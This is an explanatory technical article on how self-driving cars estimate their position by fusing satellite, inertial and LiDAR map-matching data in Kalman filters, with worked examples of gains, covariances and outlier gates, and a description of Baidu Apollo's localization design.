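# Multi-sensor fusion in self-driving car localization: how Kalman filters combine satellite, inertial and perception data, and why the result can be wrong

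## What a self-driving car needs to know about its position, and which sensors tell it

Localization means working out where a vehicle is on a map and which way it faces. Self-driving cars mostly do this by combining satellite positioning, inertial sensors that measure the car's own motion, and matches between a stored map and what the car's laser scanners or cameras detect. Software merges these inputs into one estimate, called the fused position, usually with a Kalman filter, which weights each input by its stated uncertainty. No single input is accurate enough on every road and in all weather, and the combination normally does better than any input alone. The fused position can still be wrong, and a car that steers by a wrong position can leave its lane even when no sensor is broken and no obstacle is in the way.

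### Why the position has to be right to within centimetres

A phone giving directions only has to identify the right road, because the driver can see the lane. Many self-driving cars rely on a map for much more than directions, and the map is useful only if the car locates itself on it correctly. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, maps lane markers, kerbs, stop signs and crosswalks before its cars operate in a new area. The cars then match live sensor data to this map to find their exact position on the road.

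The perception, planning and control software all use the car's position. Perception detects the objects around the car and uses the car's position to place them on the map. Planning chooses a path along the mapped lanes, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) point out in *Drift with Devil* that position errors are hard to catch in highly automated systems because only localization is meant to detect that the car is leaving the road, while perception detects obstacles. The car can therefore drive off the road even when perception is working correctly.

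The same study computes how large a sideways error can be before a car leaves its lane or the road. A car of width C, centered in a lane of width L with a shoulder of width S beside it, touches the lane line after a shift of (L − C)/2 and passes the outer edge of the shoulder after (L − C)/2 + S. For a car 2.11 m wide with its mirrors, these distances are 0.295 m and 0.895 m on a local road with a 2.7 m lane and a 0.6 m shoulder, and 0.745 m and 1.945 m on a highway with a 3.6 m lane and a 1.2 m shoulder. The local figures are somewhat strict, because lanes as narrow as 2.7 m occur mainly on quiet residential streets. A 3.3 m lane would add 0.3 m to each local margin.

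In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford (2019) asked how accurately a car must know its position to stay in its lane almost without fail. They set a goal of making road travel about a hundred times safer, which would roughly match the record of commercial aviation, and divided the permitted risk among the parts of the car. Because a localization failure passes into planning and then into control, they allowed localization only a tenth of the failures per mile that they allowed the driving software as a whole. At ordinary speeds, this comes to about one failure in a hundred million hours.

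Road geometry then determines how large the position error can be. The widest passenger vehicles have about 0.75 m to spare on each side of a freeway lane, and curves reduce this to 0.72 m. Part of that must be reserved for heading errors, since a car at a slight angle takes up more of the lane, which leaves 0.57 m for sideways position error. On local streets the bound is 0.29 m sideways, and the same lengthways because in a tight turn an error along the road soon becomes an error across it. If errors follow a bell curve and the chance of failure is one in a hundred million, the bound is 5.73 standard deviations from the mean. A bound of 0.57 m therefore requires a standard deviation of about 0.10 m, with 95% of errors under 0.20 m. On local streets, 95% of errors must stay under 0.10 m.

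Easier tasks tolerate much larger position errors. For local roads, *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives sideways error limits of 0.33 m for keeping within a lane, 1.38 m for identifying the lane and 2.89 m for identifying the road. A position accurate to two metres can therefore be good enough for navigation but too inaccurate for steering.

### How a wrong position becomes wrong steering

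The steering controller is designed to keep the car in the centre of its lane, but it can act only on the estimated position. Suppose the car is exactly in the centre and the estimate places it 0.3 m too far to the right. The controller steers left until the estimated offset from the centre is zero, which leaves the car 0.3 m left of centre.

Let y be the car's true distance to the right of the centre line and y + e the estimated distance, where e is the estimation error. The controller drives y + e to zero, so the car settles at y = −e, off the centre line by the same amount as the estimation error but in the opposite direction. In Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, the controller makes these corrections 100 times a second, so the car follows the estimate closely. A better controller would not help, because it would only follow the false centre line more exactly.

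On the narrow local road described above, an estimate 0.9 m too far to the left therefore brings the car's right side to the outer edge of the shoulder. An error along the road causes problems at junctions, where the car stops or turns too early or too late. Stop lines in the United States are only 0.3 to 0.6 m wide.

### Satellite positioning

*Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) sorts a car's inputs into absolute and relative ones. An absolute input gives the car's position on the Earth or on the map, while a relative input gives its movement since some earlier moment and so needs a known starting point.

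Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, Galileo and BeiDou, are the main source of absolute position. The receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from satellites whose positions it knows, and converts the times into distances. Three distances would fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect, but its inexpensive clock drifts too much for that, so the receiver treats the clock error as a fourth unknown and needs a fourth satellite. *GNSS-based Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Ballal and Al-Naffouri) gives the accuracy of mass-market receivers as 3 to 5 m. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which describes the localization system of Baidu's Apollo, gives about 10 m for a receiver working alone. Neither is accurate enough to tell which lane the car is in.

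Much of this error comes from small mistakes in the satellites' stated orbits and clocks and from delays in the atmosphere. A second receiver nearby, at a precisely surveyed spot, has almost the same errors at the same time. Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) subtracts that reference station's observations from the car's, and the shared errors largely cancel. RTK also measures the signal more precisely. An ordinary receiver times a code in the signal whose steps are about 300 m long, whereas RTK measures the radio wave that carries the code, which has a wavelength of about 19 cm. Every cycle of the wave looks the same, so the receiver has to work out how many whole cycles lie between it and each satellite. With the right count and a clear sky, the position is accurate to less than 10 cm.

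Tall buildings and trees make RTK less reliable because they block some satellites. The receiver may then fail to settle the count of whole wavelengths, which leaves it with only sub-metre accuracy. Even a brief loss of signal can make the count jump. Wan and colleagues show a street where blocked signals made the RTK position unstable while laser matching still worked well. Corrections also quickly lose their validity once the car is more than about 20 km from the reference station.

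Reflections are worse than blockage in one respect, because the receiver still produces a position. A signal that bounces off a building travels further than a direct one, so the measured distance to the satellite is too long. The reference station cannot correct this error because the reflection happens at the car, not at the station. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) reports errors of more than 3 m, and Liu and colleagues report 50 m or more in the densest parts of cities. The two figures describe different surroundings, but even the smaller error exceeds the width of many lanes.

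Satellite position fixes also arrive infrequently. Baidu's published design receives five a second, and Shen and colleagues report one a second in the released Apollo software.

### Inertial sensors and wheel odometers

The inertial measurement unit (IMU) covers gaps in the other sensors' data. Its three accelerometers measure acceleration along three axes, and its three gyroscopes measure rotation around them. Apollo reads the IMU 200 times a second. The IMU needs no outside signal, so tunnels, darkness and snow do not interrupt it.

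The IMU gives only relative motion. Software calculates position by adding up the acceleration readings twice, first into speed and then into distance. A constant error b in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, becomes half a metre after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute. This growth is called drift, and its rate depends on the quality of the sensor. Liu and colleagues warn that the cheap units suitable for mass production may not keep the position accurate enough when the satellite signal is lost.

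Most cars also have a wheel odometer, which counts wheel turns to measure speed. Its readings need adding up only once, so its errors grow more slowly, but skidding or a wrong value for the wheel's diameter can still make its speed measurement inaccurate. *Online IMU-odometer Calibration using GNSS Measurements for Autonomous Ground Vehicle Localization* (2025) lists small mistakes in the IMU's bias, the odometer's scale and the assumed placement of the two sensors as causes of rapid drift. Absolute positions limit these errors by letting the software estimate the bias and subtract it. Waymo's cars carry two inertial systems that check each other, and either can take over if the other develops a fault, but both measure only relative motion, so the car still needs another source for its absolute position.

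### Map matching

The other main source of absolute position is map matching. A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. In Baidu's published design, the map divides the ground into small cells and stores the average height of each one and how strongly its surface reflects laser light. The software shifts the current scan across the map in small steps and keeps the position where the two match best. It does this ten times a second in the published design and five times a second in the released software.

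Over 48 km of ordinary roads, Wan and colleagues measured a typical horizontal error of 7.5 cm with LiDAR and IMU alone. The largest error was 0.56 m, which exceeds the bound that Reid and colleagues set for local streets. A 48 km drive is also far too short to show whether failures occur only once in a hundred million hours, as they should.

Map matching goes wrong when the surroundings have changed since they were mapped. Baidu tested its software in a district where workers had repaved the road after the mapping drive. A version that compared only the brightness of reflections was wrong by up to 11.9 m. When the software also compared heights, and adjusted the weight of each cue as conditions changed, the largest error fell to 0.32 m. Comparing heights may help less where roadworks have also changed the height of the street. Heavy rain, fog and snow can also cause problems because they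 degrade the scan itself.

In some places, a lidar scan contains too little to match against the map. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) names tunnels as a problem, along with moving objects, which appear in the scan but not in the map. *GLIO2* (2026) describes a test on a straight bridge 5.66 km long, with heavy traffic around the car. Scans from different points along such a bridge look much the same. The railings fix the car's sideways position well but leave its position along the road uncertain. The system in *GLIO2* builds its map as it drives, but a stored map of a uniform bridge has the same weakness.

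Methods that align scans with a prior map also need a good starting guess, as *Odyssey* (2025), a driving dataset for testing localization without satellites, points out. With a poor guess, the software may search in the wrong place or settle on a stretch of road that only resembles the right one.

Cameras can do map matching too, at lower cost. They need light, which LiDAR does not, and they suffer in the same bad weather.

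### Lane detection

A camera can also detect the painted lane lines and measure how far the car is from each. This gives the car's position within the lane, which matters most for steering, without using satellites. But the lines look alike for hundreds of metres, so they hardly help locate the car along the road, and a car centred in the wrong lane gets much the same reading as one centred in the correct lane. Snow, darkness and worn paint can also prevent the camera from detecting the lines at all.

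### Noise and offset

The errors described so far are either noise or offsets, and this distinction matters more than their size because averaging reduces only noise. Noise is random scatter around the true value. An offset is a lasting error in one direction, such as an accelerometer's bias or the error from a signal that keeps bouncing off the same tower. Averaging ten independent readings, each with a scatter of 10 cm, reduces the scatter to about 3 cm, but if all ten are also offset 10 cm to the left, the average has the same offset.

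An offset also undermines safety calculations that assume position estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true position. In the freeway case above, the standard deviation was about 0.10 m and the bound was 0.57 m. A steady offset of 0.30 m leaves only 0.27 m on that side, or 2.7 standard deviations. The chance of crossing the bound rises from about one in a hundred million to about one in 300, even though the scatter in the readings is unchanged.

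### Jamming and spoofing

People can also cause errors deliberately, and satellite signals are an easy target because they are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Jamming drowns out or degrades the signal without being designed to mislead, while spoofing uses counterfeit signals to make the receiver report a false position or time.

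According to CANSO, aircraft systems generally detect jamming, but current ones do not automatically detect spoofing. The difference also matters for a car, because the IMU and map matching can fill the gap left by a jammed receiver for a while, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps delivering positions that may look normal. If those positions err steadily to one side, the driving software has to deal with an offset. In its *Report on Road & Automotive User Needs and Requirements*, the European Union's space agency, EUSPA, asks for horizontal accuracy better than 20 cm in automated driving and, as a separate requirement, robustness against spoofing.

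## How a Kalman filter weighs a prediction against a measurement

How far a false reading can move the fused position depends on the weight the software gives it. A Kalman filter calculates a new weight for every reading from the stated uncertainty of its own prediction and the stated uncertainty of the reading. Fixed weights would work badly because GNSS works best under open sky, while map matching works better where buildings give the scan plenty of shapes to match.

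*A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) set out the method in recursive form. The filter stores only the latest estimate and its uncertainty, and revises both when a reading arrives, so it never has to reprocess old data. That suited the small computers of the 1960s, and NASA used the method to navigate the Apollo spacecraft. *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), a NASA handbook, reports that the agency has flown such filters on well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions and many others without ever attributing a failure to one. Unlike spacecraft, however, cars drive between buildings that reflect satellite signals, and the handbook warns that good practice in one discipline does not always carry over to another.

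### The state and its covariance

The state is the list of numbers the filter estimates. For a car, these are normally its position, velocity and attitude (heading and tilt). Many filters also include the biases of the inertial sensors, which brings the state in Baidu's Apollo to 15 elements.

The covariance describes how large the errors in those numbers are likely to be. For a single number, it is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, so a position with a standard deviation of 0.1 m has a variance of 0.01 m². For several numbers, it is a square table, or matrix, with the variances on its diagonal. The other entries describe how much the errors in two quantities tend to vary together.

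Those other entries let the filter use a position reading to correct quantities that no sensor measures directly. If the estimate of the car's sideways speed is slightly too low, the predicted position falls further behind the true one at every step, so errors in speed and position become linked. A map match that places the car to the right of its predicted position is then also evidence that the car is moving to the right faster than estimated, so the filter corrects both the position and the speed.

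### The predict and update equations

The filter alternates between two steps. It first predicts where the car should be by now:

x⁻ = F x

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

When a reading z arrives, it updates that prediction:

d = z − H x⁻

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹

x⁺ = x⁻ + K d

P⁺ = P⁻ − K H P⁻

The filter then uses x⁺ and P⁺ as x and P in the next round. A raised T means that the rows and columns of a matrix are swapped, and S⁻¹ is the inverse of S, which is 1/S when S is a single number.

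| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, P | State and covariance after the previous round |
| x⁻, P⁻ | Predicted state and its covariance, before the new reading |
| x⁺, P⁺ | Updated state and its covariance, after the new reading |
| F | Motion model: how the state changes over one time step |
| Q | Extra uncertainty for whatever the motion model leaves out |
| z, R | The reading and the covariance of its noise |
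| H | Converts a state into the reading that the sensor should give |
| d | Innovation: the reading minus the predicted reading |
| S | Covariance that the innovation should have |
| K | Kalman gain: the share of the innovation that the filter adds |

In *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, Welch and Bishop (2004) call the values before the reading *a priori* and those after it *a posteriori*, and much of the literature follows them.

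In a car, the Kalman filter normally uses IMU data to make the prediction, not as a reading z. The software integrates the measured acceleration and rotation to move the state forward, while GNSS and map matching supply the readings for the update.

The term F P Fᵀ carries the old uncertainty forward. For a state with only a position and a velocity, the model adds Δt times the velocity to the position over a time Δt. The variance of the position grows from Pₚₚ to Pₚₚ + 2Δt·Pₚᵥ + Δt²·Pᵥᵥ, where Pᵥᵥ is the variance of the velocity and Pₚᵥ is the covariance of position and velocity. If the velocity has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s and the errors start out uncorrelated, ten seconds without a reading add 1 m² of variance. A position that was accurate to a few centimetres is then accurate only to about a metre. The filter also adds Q, which according to Shen and colleagues is typically a constant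 that engineers use to tune the system.

The update then weighs the variance of the prediction, P⁻, against the variance of the measurement, R. When the filter estimates a single quantity and the sensor measures it directly, H is 1 and the gain reduces to K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R). If the prediction is much less certain than the measurement, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement. In the opposite case, K is close to 0 and the estimate barely changes.

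When the filter tracks both position and velocity, the same formula lets a position reading correct the velocity too. Suppose the predicted position has a variance of 0.01 m², the covariance between position and velocity is 0.005 m²/s, and the position reading has a variance of 0.01 m². The gain is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 for the position and 0.005/0.02 = 0.25 per second for the velocity. If the reading is 5 cm ahead of the prediction, the filter moves its position estimate forward by 2.5 cm and raises its velocity estimate by 1.25 cm/s.

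### A worked update in one dimension

In this example, the state is only the car's sideways position, in metres to the right of the lane centre. The filter predicts 0 m with a variance of 0.01 m², or a standard deviation of 10 cm. Map matching then gives +0.05 m with the same variance.

The innovation is 0.05 m and its variance S is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 m². The gain is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so the filter adds half the innovation and the estimate becomes 0.025 m. The estimate's variance also halves, to 0.005 m².

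GNSS now gives a position of −0.10 m with a variance of 0.04 m² (a standard deviation of 20 cm), which puts the car on the opposite side of the centre from map matching. The innovation is −0.10 − 0.025 = −0.125 m, S is 0.005 + 0.04 = 0.045 m², and the gain is 0.005/0.045 = 0.11. The estimate moves about 1.4 cm left, to 0.011 m, with a variance of 0.0044 m² (a standard deviation of 6.7 cm).

A weighted average gives the same answer when each value is weighted by one over its variance. The prediction and the map match each have a weight of 100 and GNSS has a weight of 25, so the average is (0 + 5 − 2.5)/225 = 0.011 m, and its variance is 1/225 = 0.0044 m². The order of the readings therefore does not affect the estimate. If GNSS had come first, its gain would have been 0.2 and the map match's gain would have been 0.44, but the final estimate would still have been 0.011 m.

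The gain of 0.5 in this example is fairly high. With map matching as the only correction, the gain stays at 0.5 only if Q adds 0.005 m² between readings, an uncertainty of 7 cm per step. A good IMU drifts far less than that in a tenth of a second. With an uncertainty of 1 cm per step, the predicted variance settles at about 0.001 m² and the gain at about 0.1, so the filter needs several readings to move most of the way to a new position. This makes the estimate smooth but slows the correction of errors.

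### The covariance does not depend on the measured values

The two readings in the example are 15 cm apart, and the variance after both is 0.0044 m². The variance would be the same if they agreed to the millimetre or, without a gate, if they were ten metres apart, because the equations for P⁻, S, K and P⁺ contain F, Q, H and R but not the reading z.

Kalman's *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* derives an equation for the covariance of the error and obtains the filter's coefficients from its solution, without further calculation. Carpenter and D'Souza point out that an engineer could therefore compute every gain before any measurements arrive and store the results in a table indexed by time.

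The covariance of a linear filter predicts how large the errors should be if the model is right, not how large they actually are. It can be small even when the inputs disagree.

Driving software recalculates R for each reading, so R can rise when a sensor's data are poor. For LiDAR, Baidu's system derives R from how widely the good matches spread around the best one. For GNSS, it uses how well the satellite observations fit the computed position. Even so, a disagreement between two accepted readings does not by itself enlarge the covariance of the filter's estimate.

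### The gate

Most filters therefore check each innovation before they use it. Since S is the covariance that the innovation should have, the filter can compare the two:

χ² = dᵀ S⁻¹ d

For a single quantity this is d²/S, the innovation measured in standard deviations and then squared. If the model is right and the noise follows a bell curve, this value has a chi-squared distribution. Shen and colleagues describe the test as one of the most widely used outlier detectors for Kalman filters and give 3.841 as the usual threshold. In one dimension, 95% of good readings fall below that threshold. Its square root is 1.96, so the gate accepts any reading within 1.96 standard deviations of the predicted one.

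The GNSS reading in the example has a test value of 0.125²/0.045, or about 0.35, and passes easily. It differed from the map-matching result by 15 cm, which is ordinary given these uncertainties. The gate would have accepted any GNSS reading within 0.42 m of the estimate.

The threshold depends on how many quantities the filter tests together. *Critical Values for Chi-Square*, a standard table, gives 5.991 for two dimensions and 7.815 for three at the same 95% level. A filter that used the one-dimensional threshold of 3.841 for a two-dimensional position would reject about 15% of good readings instead of 5%.

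If the filter rejects 5% of good readings, a receiver that delivers five positions a second will lose a good one every four seconds on average. An occasional loss does little harm, because the next reading soon follows. A threshold of 6.635 would reject only 1% of good one-dimensional readings, but it would let more bad readings through.

The width of the gate in metres is not fixed. It is 1.96 times the square root of S, and S contains the filter's own uncertainty. For a GNSS reading with a standard deviation of 0.20 m, the gate and the gain change together:

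| Standard deviation of the predicted position | Gate, either side of the prediction | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 m | 0.42 m | 0.11 |
| 0.20 m | 0.55 m | 0.50 |
| 0.50 m | 1.06 m | 0.86 |
| 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 0.96 |

It is reasonable for the gate to widen when the prediction is uncertain. After a long tunnel, the predicted position may be a metre out, and a narrow gate would reject the readings that could correct it. But the gain is also highest when the gate is widest, so the filter accepts a wider range of readings just when they have the most influence on its estimate.

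The gate also widens when the reading has a large stated uncertainty, but the filter then gives the reading little weight. If the standard deviation were 1 m for the GNSS reading and 0.07 m for the predicted position, the gate would extend almost 2 m to each side, but the gain would be only 0.005. The filter would accept a reading 1 m from the prediction and move its position estimate half a centimetre towards it.

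The order of the readings made no difference to the estimate, but it does affect the gate. In the example, map matching came first, and the test values were 0.13 for map matching and 0.35 for GNSS. With GNSS first, they would have been 0.20 for GNSS and 0.27 for map matching. All of these pass, but when two inputs disagree strongly, the second is tested against an estimate that has already moved towards the first.

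Shen and colleagues note that a filter may discard a rejected reading or use it in part. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a switch with three settings for each type of measurement: accept it if it passes, always ignore it, or always use it. The last setting matters because a large innovation shows only that the reading and the prediction disagree, and sometimes the prediction is wrong.

The same handbook calls the gate unnecessary for a purely linear filter. If every assumption holds, a large innovation is just a rare instance of the noise the filter already models, so the gain gives it the right weight and discarding it wastes information. The handbook calls the gate essential for the extended filter described below, whose approximations hold only for small corrections. Cars have a further problem, because many of their worst readings, such as reflected satellite signals, do not fit the filter's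 noise model.

### What the filter's optimality assumes

*Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), a report from a US Navy weapons centre, defines the filter's function as producing a "current optimal estimate". *Optimal* here means that the average squared error is as small as possible. No other method does better if the noise follows a bell curve. With other kinds of noise, the filter is still the best of the linear methods, which only add up weighted readings.

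Both results depend on several conditions. The motion and the measurements must follow the linear equations in F and H. The noise in each must average zero and be independent from one moment to the next, and the motion noise must be independent of the measurement noise. Q, R and the starting covariance must be correct. The readings must also contain enough information to determine every part of the state. Position readings from a parked car, for example, cannot be used to determine which way it faces.

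Some of these conditions hold better than others on the road. An IMU measures the car's motion even during a skid, so a motion model built on it makes few assumptions about driving, whereas one that uses wheel speeds assumes that the tyres grip.

The condition that noise averages to zero is harder to meet. Wan and colleagues model the noise in both the LiDAR and GNSS positions as zero-mean, which is standard practice. Near a tower that reflects satellite signals, this assumption is false for as long as the reflection lasts. The resulting offset enters the estimate without increasing the covariance.

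The assumption that measurement errors are independent over time fails in similar situations. A map matcher that runs ten times a second compares nearly the same scan with nearly the same stretch of map each time, so if the map is out of date, successive readings may repeat the same error. The filter treats each reading as separate evidence, so its covariance shrinks even though the shared error remains.

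A wrong R can make a reading do harm. Carpenter and D'Souza give a longer form of the covariance update, known as Joseph's formula, which holds for any gain and not just the best one:

P⁺ = (I − K H) P⁻ (I − K H)ᵀ + K R Kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which is 1 in one dimension. In the worked example, the reported GNSS standard deviation was 0.20 m. Suppose the true value was 0.50 m, a variance of 0.25 m². The filter still uses a gain of 0.11, because it computes the gain from the reported value. The true variance of the estimate then rises from 0.005 m² to 0.889² × 0.005 + 0.111² × 0.25 = 0.0070 m². The GNSS reading has made the estimate worse, raising its standard deviation from 7.1 to 8.4 cm, while the filter calculates that it has fallen to 6.7 cm. With the correct R, the gain would have been 0.02 and the reading would have improved the estimate slightly.

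The innovations offer a partial check on these assumptions. If the assumptions hold, the innovations average zero, are uncorrelated from one reading to the next, and vary as much as S predicts. Engineers can compare recorded innovations with these properties and adjust Q and R. However, the comparison needs many readings, and it tests only whether the readings agree with the filter's predictions, not whether either is accurate.

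### Linear, extended and unscented filters

Shen and colleagues surveyed 18 papers on localization by sensor fusion from the leading robotics conferences of 2018 and 2019. Fourteen used a Kalman filter: seven linear, four extended and three unscented. The other four used methods such as a neural network or an optimization over many past positions at once. The survey is several years old and covers research papers, not cars on the road.

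A linear Kalman filter needs a motion model that computes each new value by adding fixed multiples of the old ones. A car's motion does not fit such a model because its change in position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. If the car drives 20 m at an angle θ to the road, it moves 20 cos θ m along the road and 20 sin θ m across it, and neither distance is a fixed multiple of θ.

The extended Kalman filter uses the full nonlinear equations to move the estimate forward. To compute the covariance and the gain, it approximates each equation with a straight line of the same slope at the current estimate. F and H then depend on the estimate, so the readings do affect the covariance a little, by changing where the filter takes the slopes.

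The straight line is a good enough approximation when the uncertainty is small. With a heading known to 1°, the car in the example has a sideways uncertainty of 0.35 m after 20 m, and the straight line gives almost exactly this value. It also puts the car's average distance along the road at the full 20 m, which is only 3 mm too far. With a heading known only to 20°, as might happen just after the system starts, the true average is 1.2 m short of 20 m, but the extended filter's estimate is still 20 m.

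Carpenter and D'Souza warn that the extended filter's estimate is no longer exactly the average of the possible states, that its covariance is only approximate, and that the filter may fail to converge from some starting points. Rounding and approximation can also produce a covariance with a negative variance in some direction, which is mathematically impossible. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend Joseph's formula partly because it makes this much less likely. They still treat the extended filter as the basis of good practice because of its long record in flight.

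The unscented filter picks a small set of sample states, called sigma points, whose average and spread match the current estimate and covariance. It puts each point through the true equations instead of using slopes, then computes a new average and spread from the results. For the uncertain heading above, three points are enough. The estimate itself has a weight of two thirds, and the points √3 standard deviations to either side have a weight of one sixth each. The weighted average of the results reproduces the 1.2 m shortfall that the extended filter missed.

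The method takes more computation because it runs the motion model once for each point. A common choice is two points for every element of the state plus one, which makes 31 runs for a 15-element state. *Quaternion-based Unscented Kalman Filter for 6-DoF Vision-based Inertial Navigation in GPS-denied Regions* (2024) uses the method for inertial navigation with a 16-element state.

### Why navigation favours the error-state form

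An error-state filter estimates the error in the car's position, velocity and attitude instead of those quantities themselves. *Quaternion kinematics for the error-state Kalman filter* (2017), a detailed derivation of the method, describes a cycle that runs as follows:

1. At every IMU reading, the software integrates acceleration and rotation into a running position, velocity and attitude, with no allowance for noise. This is the nominal state.
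2. Alongside it, the filter carries forward the covariance of the error in the nominal state. Its best estimate of the error itself remains zero.
3. When a GNSS or map-matching position arrives, the filter compares it with the nominal state and estimates the error from the innovation.
4. The software adds this estimated error to the nominal state and resets the error to zero.

In the worked example, the nominal position is 0 m and the estimated error is 0 m with a variance of 0.01 m². The map match at +0.05 m changes the estimated error to 0.025 m. The software then moves the nominal position to 0.025 m and resets the error to zero. The result is the same as before because the two forms are identical in one dimension with linear equations.

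Attitude, the vehicle's orientation, needs different treatment because angles do not add up like distances. Headings of 359° and 1° are two degrees apart, but their plain average is 180°, which is the opposite direction. Describing attitude with three angles also fails at certain orientations, though a car would have to point straight up to reach one. Software therefore often stores attitude as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares must add up to one. An ordinary update corrects each number separately, and the squares then no longer add up to one. For this reason, *MAINS* (2023), which describes an indoor navigation system, notes that standard extended and unscented filters must be modified to handle quaternions.

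The error-state filter keeps the quaternion in the nominal state and needs only three angles to describe the small error in it. It corrects the nominal state by applying this error as a small rotation, which keeps the quaternion valid. If the filter expresses the angles relative to the car's body, their variances directly give the uncertainty in roll, pitch and heading.

Small errors also make the extended filter's approximation more accurate. The filter replaces a curve with a straight line, which is accurate over a short piece of the curve. Because the error estimate is reset to zero after every update, it stays within that short piece, provided that the nominal state is close to the truth. Errors also change slowly compared with the car's own motion, so the software can integrate the IMU hundreds of times a second and leave corrections to the slower sensors.

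Error-state filters are hard to classify as linear or extended. The equations for the error are linear, or nearly so, and Shen and colleagues classify Baidu's error-state filter as linear. But its matrices change with the car's estimated motion, as they would in an extended filter.

Specialists disagree about whether the reset should change the covariance. Some argue that resetting the error adds no information, while others point out that it changes the orientation from which the filter measures the remaining attitude error. Carpenter and D'Souza report that most applications leave the covariance unchanged, but they also cite work in which adjusting it sped up convergence and not adjusting it sometimes made the filter diverge.

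In the classical Kalman filter, the predicted growth of the error depends on the estimated path, so a poor estimate of attitude also distorts the covariance. Newer invariant filters define the error so that its growth does not depend on the path, as long as the equations of motion have a certain symmetry. Hager and Bryne (2026) compare the two approaches in *Derivations of Error-State Kalman Filter Kinematics for Globally Applicable Aided Inertial Navigation*. They consider the invariant version with errors relative to the vehicle's body generally preferable for inertial navigation, even though GNSS positions fit more naturally with errors relative to the Earth. The symmetry fails when gravity varies along the route, which matters more for an aircraft crossing a continent than for a car crossing a city.

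## How driving software combines the inputs

Baidu's 2017 design for Apollo's localization system and the current documented version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, both match LiDAR scans to a stored map and combine the result with motion data in a Kalman filter. They differ most in their use of GNSS. Apollo's filter uses satellite positions throughout the drive, whereas Autoware by default uses GNSS only to find the car's starting position.

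### Apollo's prediction from the inertial sensors

In the design that Wan and colleagues describe, the software makes a new prediction 200 times a second. It first subtracts the estimated biases from the gyroscope and accelerometer readings. It then uses the gyroscope readings to update the car's attitude, and uses the attitude to convert the measured acceleration from the car's own axes to east, north and up. After allowing for gravity and the Earth's rotation, it integrates the acceleration to update the velocity and position.

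An error-state filter runs alongside this calculation. Its state has 15 elements, three each for the errors in position, velocity, attitude, accelerometer bias and gyroscope bias. Its motion model describes how these errors affect one another. For example, a gyroscope bias tilts the estimated attitude, the tilt makes part of gravity look like horizontal acceleration, and the false acceleration builds up into errors in velocity and position. A tilt error of 0.1° produces a false acceleration of 0.017 m/s², which becomes a position error of about 0.9 m after ten seconds.

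When a LiDAR or GNSS position differs from the prediction, the filter attributes part of the difference to errors in its estimates of tilt and sensor bias. It corrects those estimates and uses them in the next prediction, which makes the inertial sensors much better at bridging gaps between position readings. But a lasting error in the position readings can also distort the bias estimates, and the prediction may then keep drifting for a while after the readings are right again.

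### How Apollo matches LiDAR scans

LiDAR matching starts from the predicted position. The software finds the heading first, because searching over the heading and both horizontal directions together would be slow. Doubling the number of steps in each would multiply the work by eight. To find the heading, the software turns the scan into an overhead image of how strongly the ground reflects laser light, then lines it up with the map using the Lucas-Kanade algorithm, which uses differences in brightness to improve the fit. The algorithm also estimates the car's horizontal shift, but Wan and colleagues found that estimate too unreliable and use only the heading. On one test route, adding this heading step cut the typical error from 15.3 to 8.1 cm.

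To find the position, the software tries every cell in a grid around the prediction. Each cell gets one probability from the reflected intensity, Pᵣ, and another from the height of the ground, Pₐ. The software combines them as

P = Pᵣ^γ × Pₐ^(1−γ)

The weight γ depends on how precisely each cue picks out a position:

γ = A / (A + B)

A is the product of the variances of the height probabilities in the two horizontal directions, and B is the same product for the intensity probabilities. Suppose the standard deviation in both directions is 0.1 m for intensity and 0.2 m for height. Then A is 0.0016, B is 0.0001 and γ is 0.94, so the result depends almost entirely on intensity.

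On the route with the repaved district, adding height data with a fixed weight cut the typical error from 48.5 to 21.6 cm, and letting the weight adapt cut it further to 5.7 cm. Adaptive weighting had the greatest effect on the largest error, which fell from 8.0 m with the fixed weight to 0.32 m.

The software also keeps the probabilities from earlier scans in the grid and moves them along with the car. If they differ strongly from the new match, it gives them less weight. It then takes the highest peak, or the second-highest if that one is nearly as high and closer to the centre of the grid, and averages the cells around it. It takes the car's height from the map, assuming the car is on the road surface.

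The covariance reflects how widely the probability spreads around the chosen position, so a single sharp peak gives a small covariance. If two narrow peaks of equal height are 2 m apart, the software chooses one, but half of the probability lies 2 m away. The variance along the line between the peaks is then ½ × 2² = 2 m², a standard deviation of 1.4 m, so the Kalman filter gives the match little weight. Only the horizontal part of the covariance depends on the scan; the software uses constants for height and heading.

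The size of the grid limits how far the matcher can search. Wan and colleagues note that a larger grid can improve the chance of recovery after the estimate has drifted. It also takes more computation, and the version of the software that runs on a single processor core uses a smaller grid.

### How Apollo computes its RTK position

Apollo computes its RTK position from raw observations of the GPS, BeiDou and Russian GLONASS satellites. It gives this position a variance of

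δ² = (BᵀWB)⁻¹ × VᵀWV / (n − r)

V contains the residuals, which are the parts of the n satellite observations that the computed position does not explain. W holds the weights of the observations, r is the number of unknowns, and B depends on the directions to the satellites. The fraction grows when the observations are less consistent with one another, and the term before it grows when the satellites are clustered in one part of the sky. If every residual doubles, the standard deviation doubles. But an error that fits all the observations equally well does not increase the stated variance.

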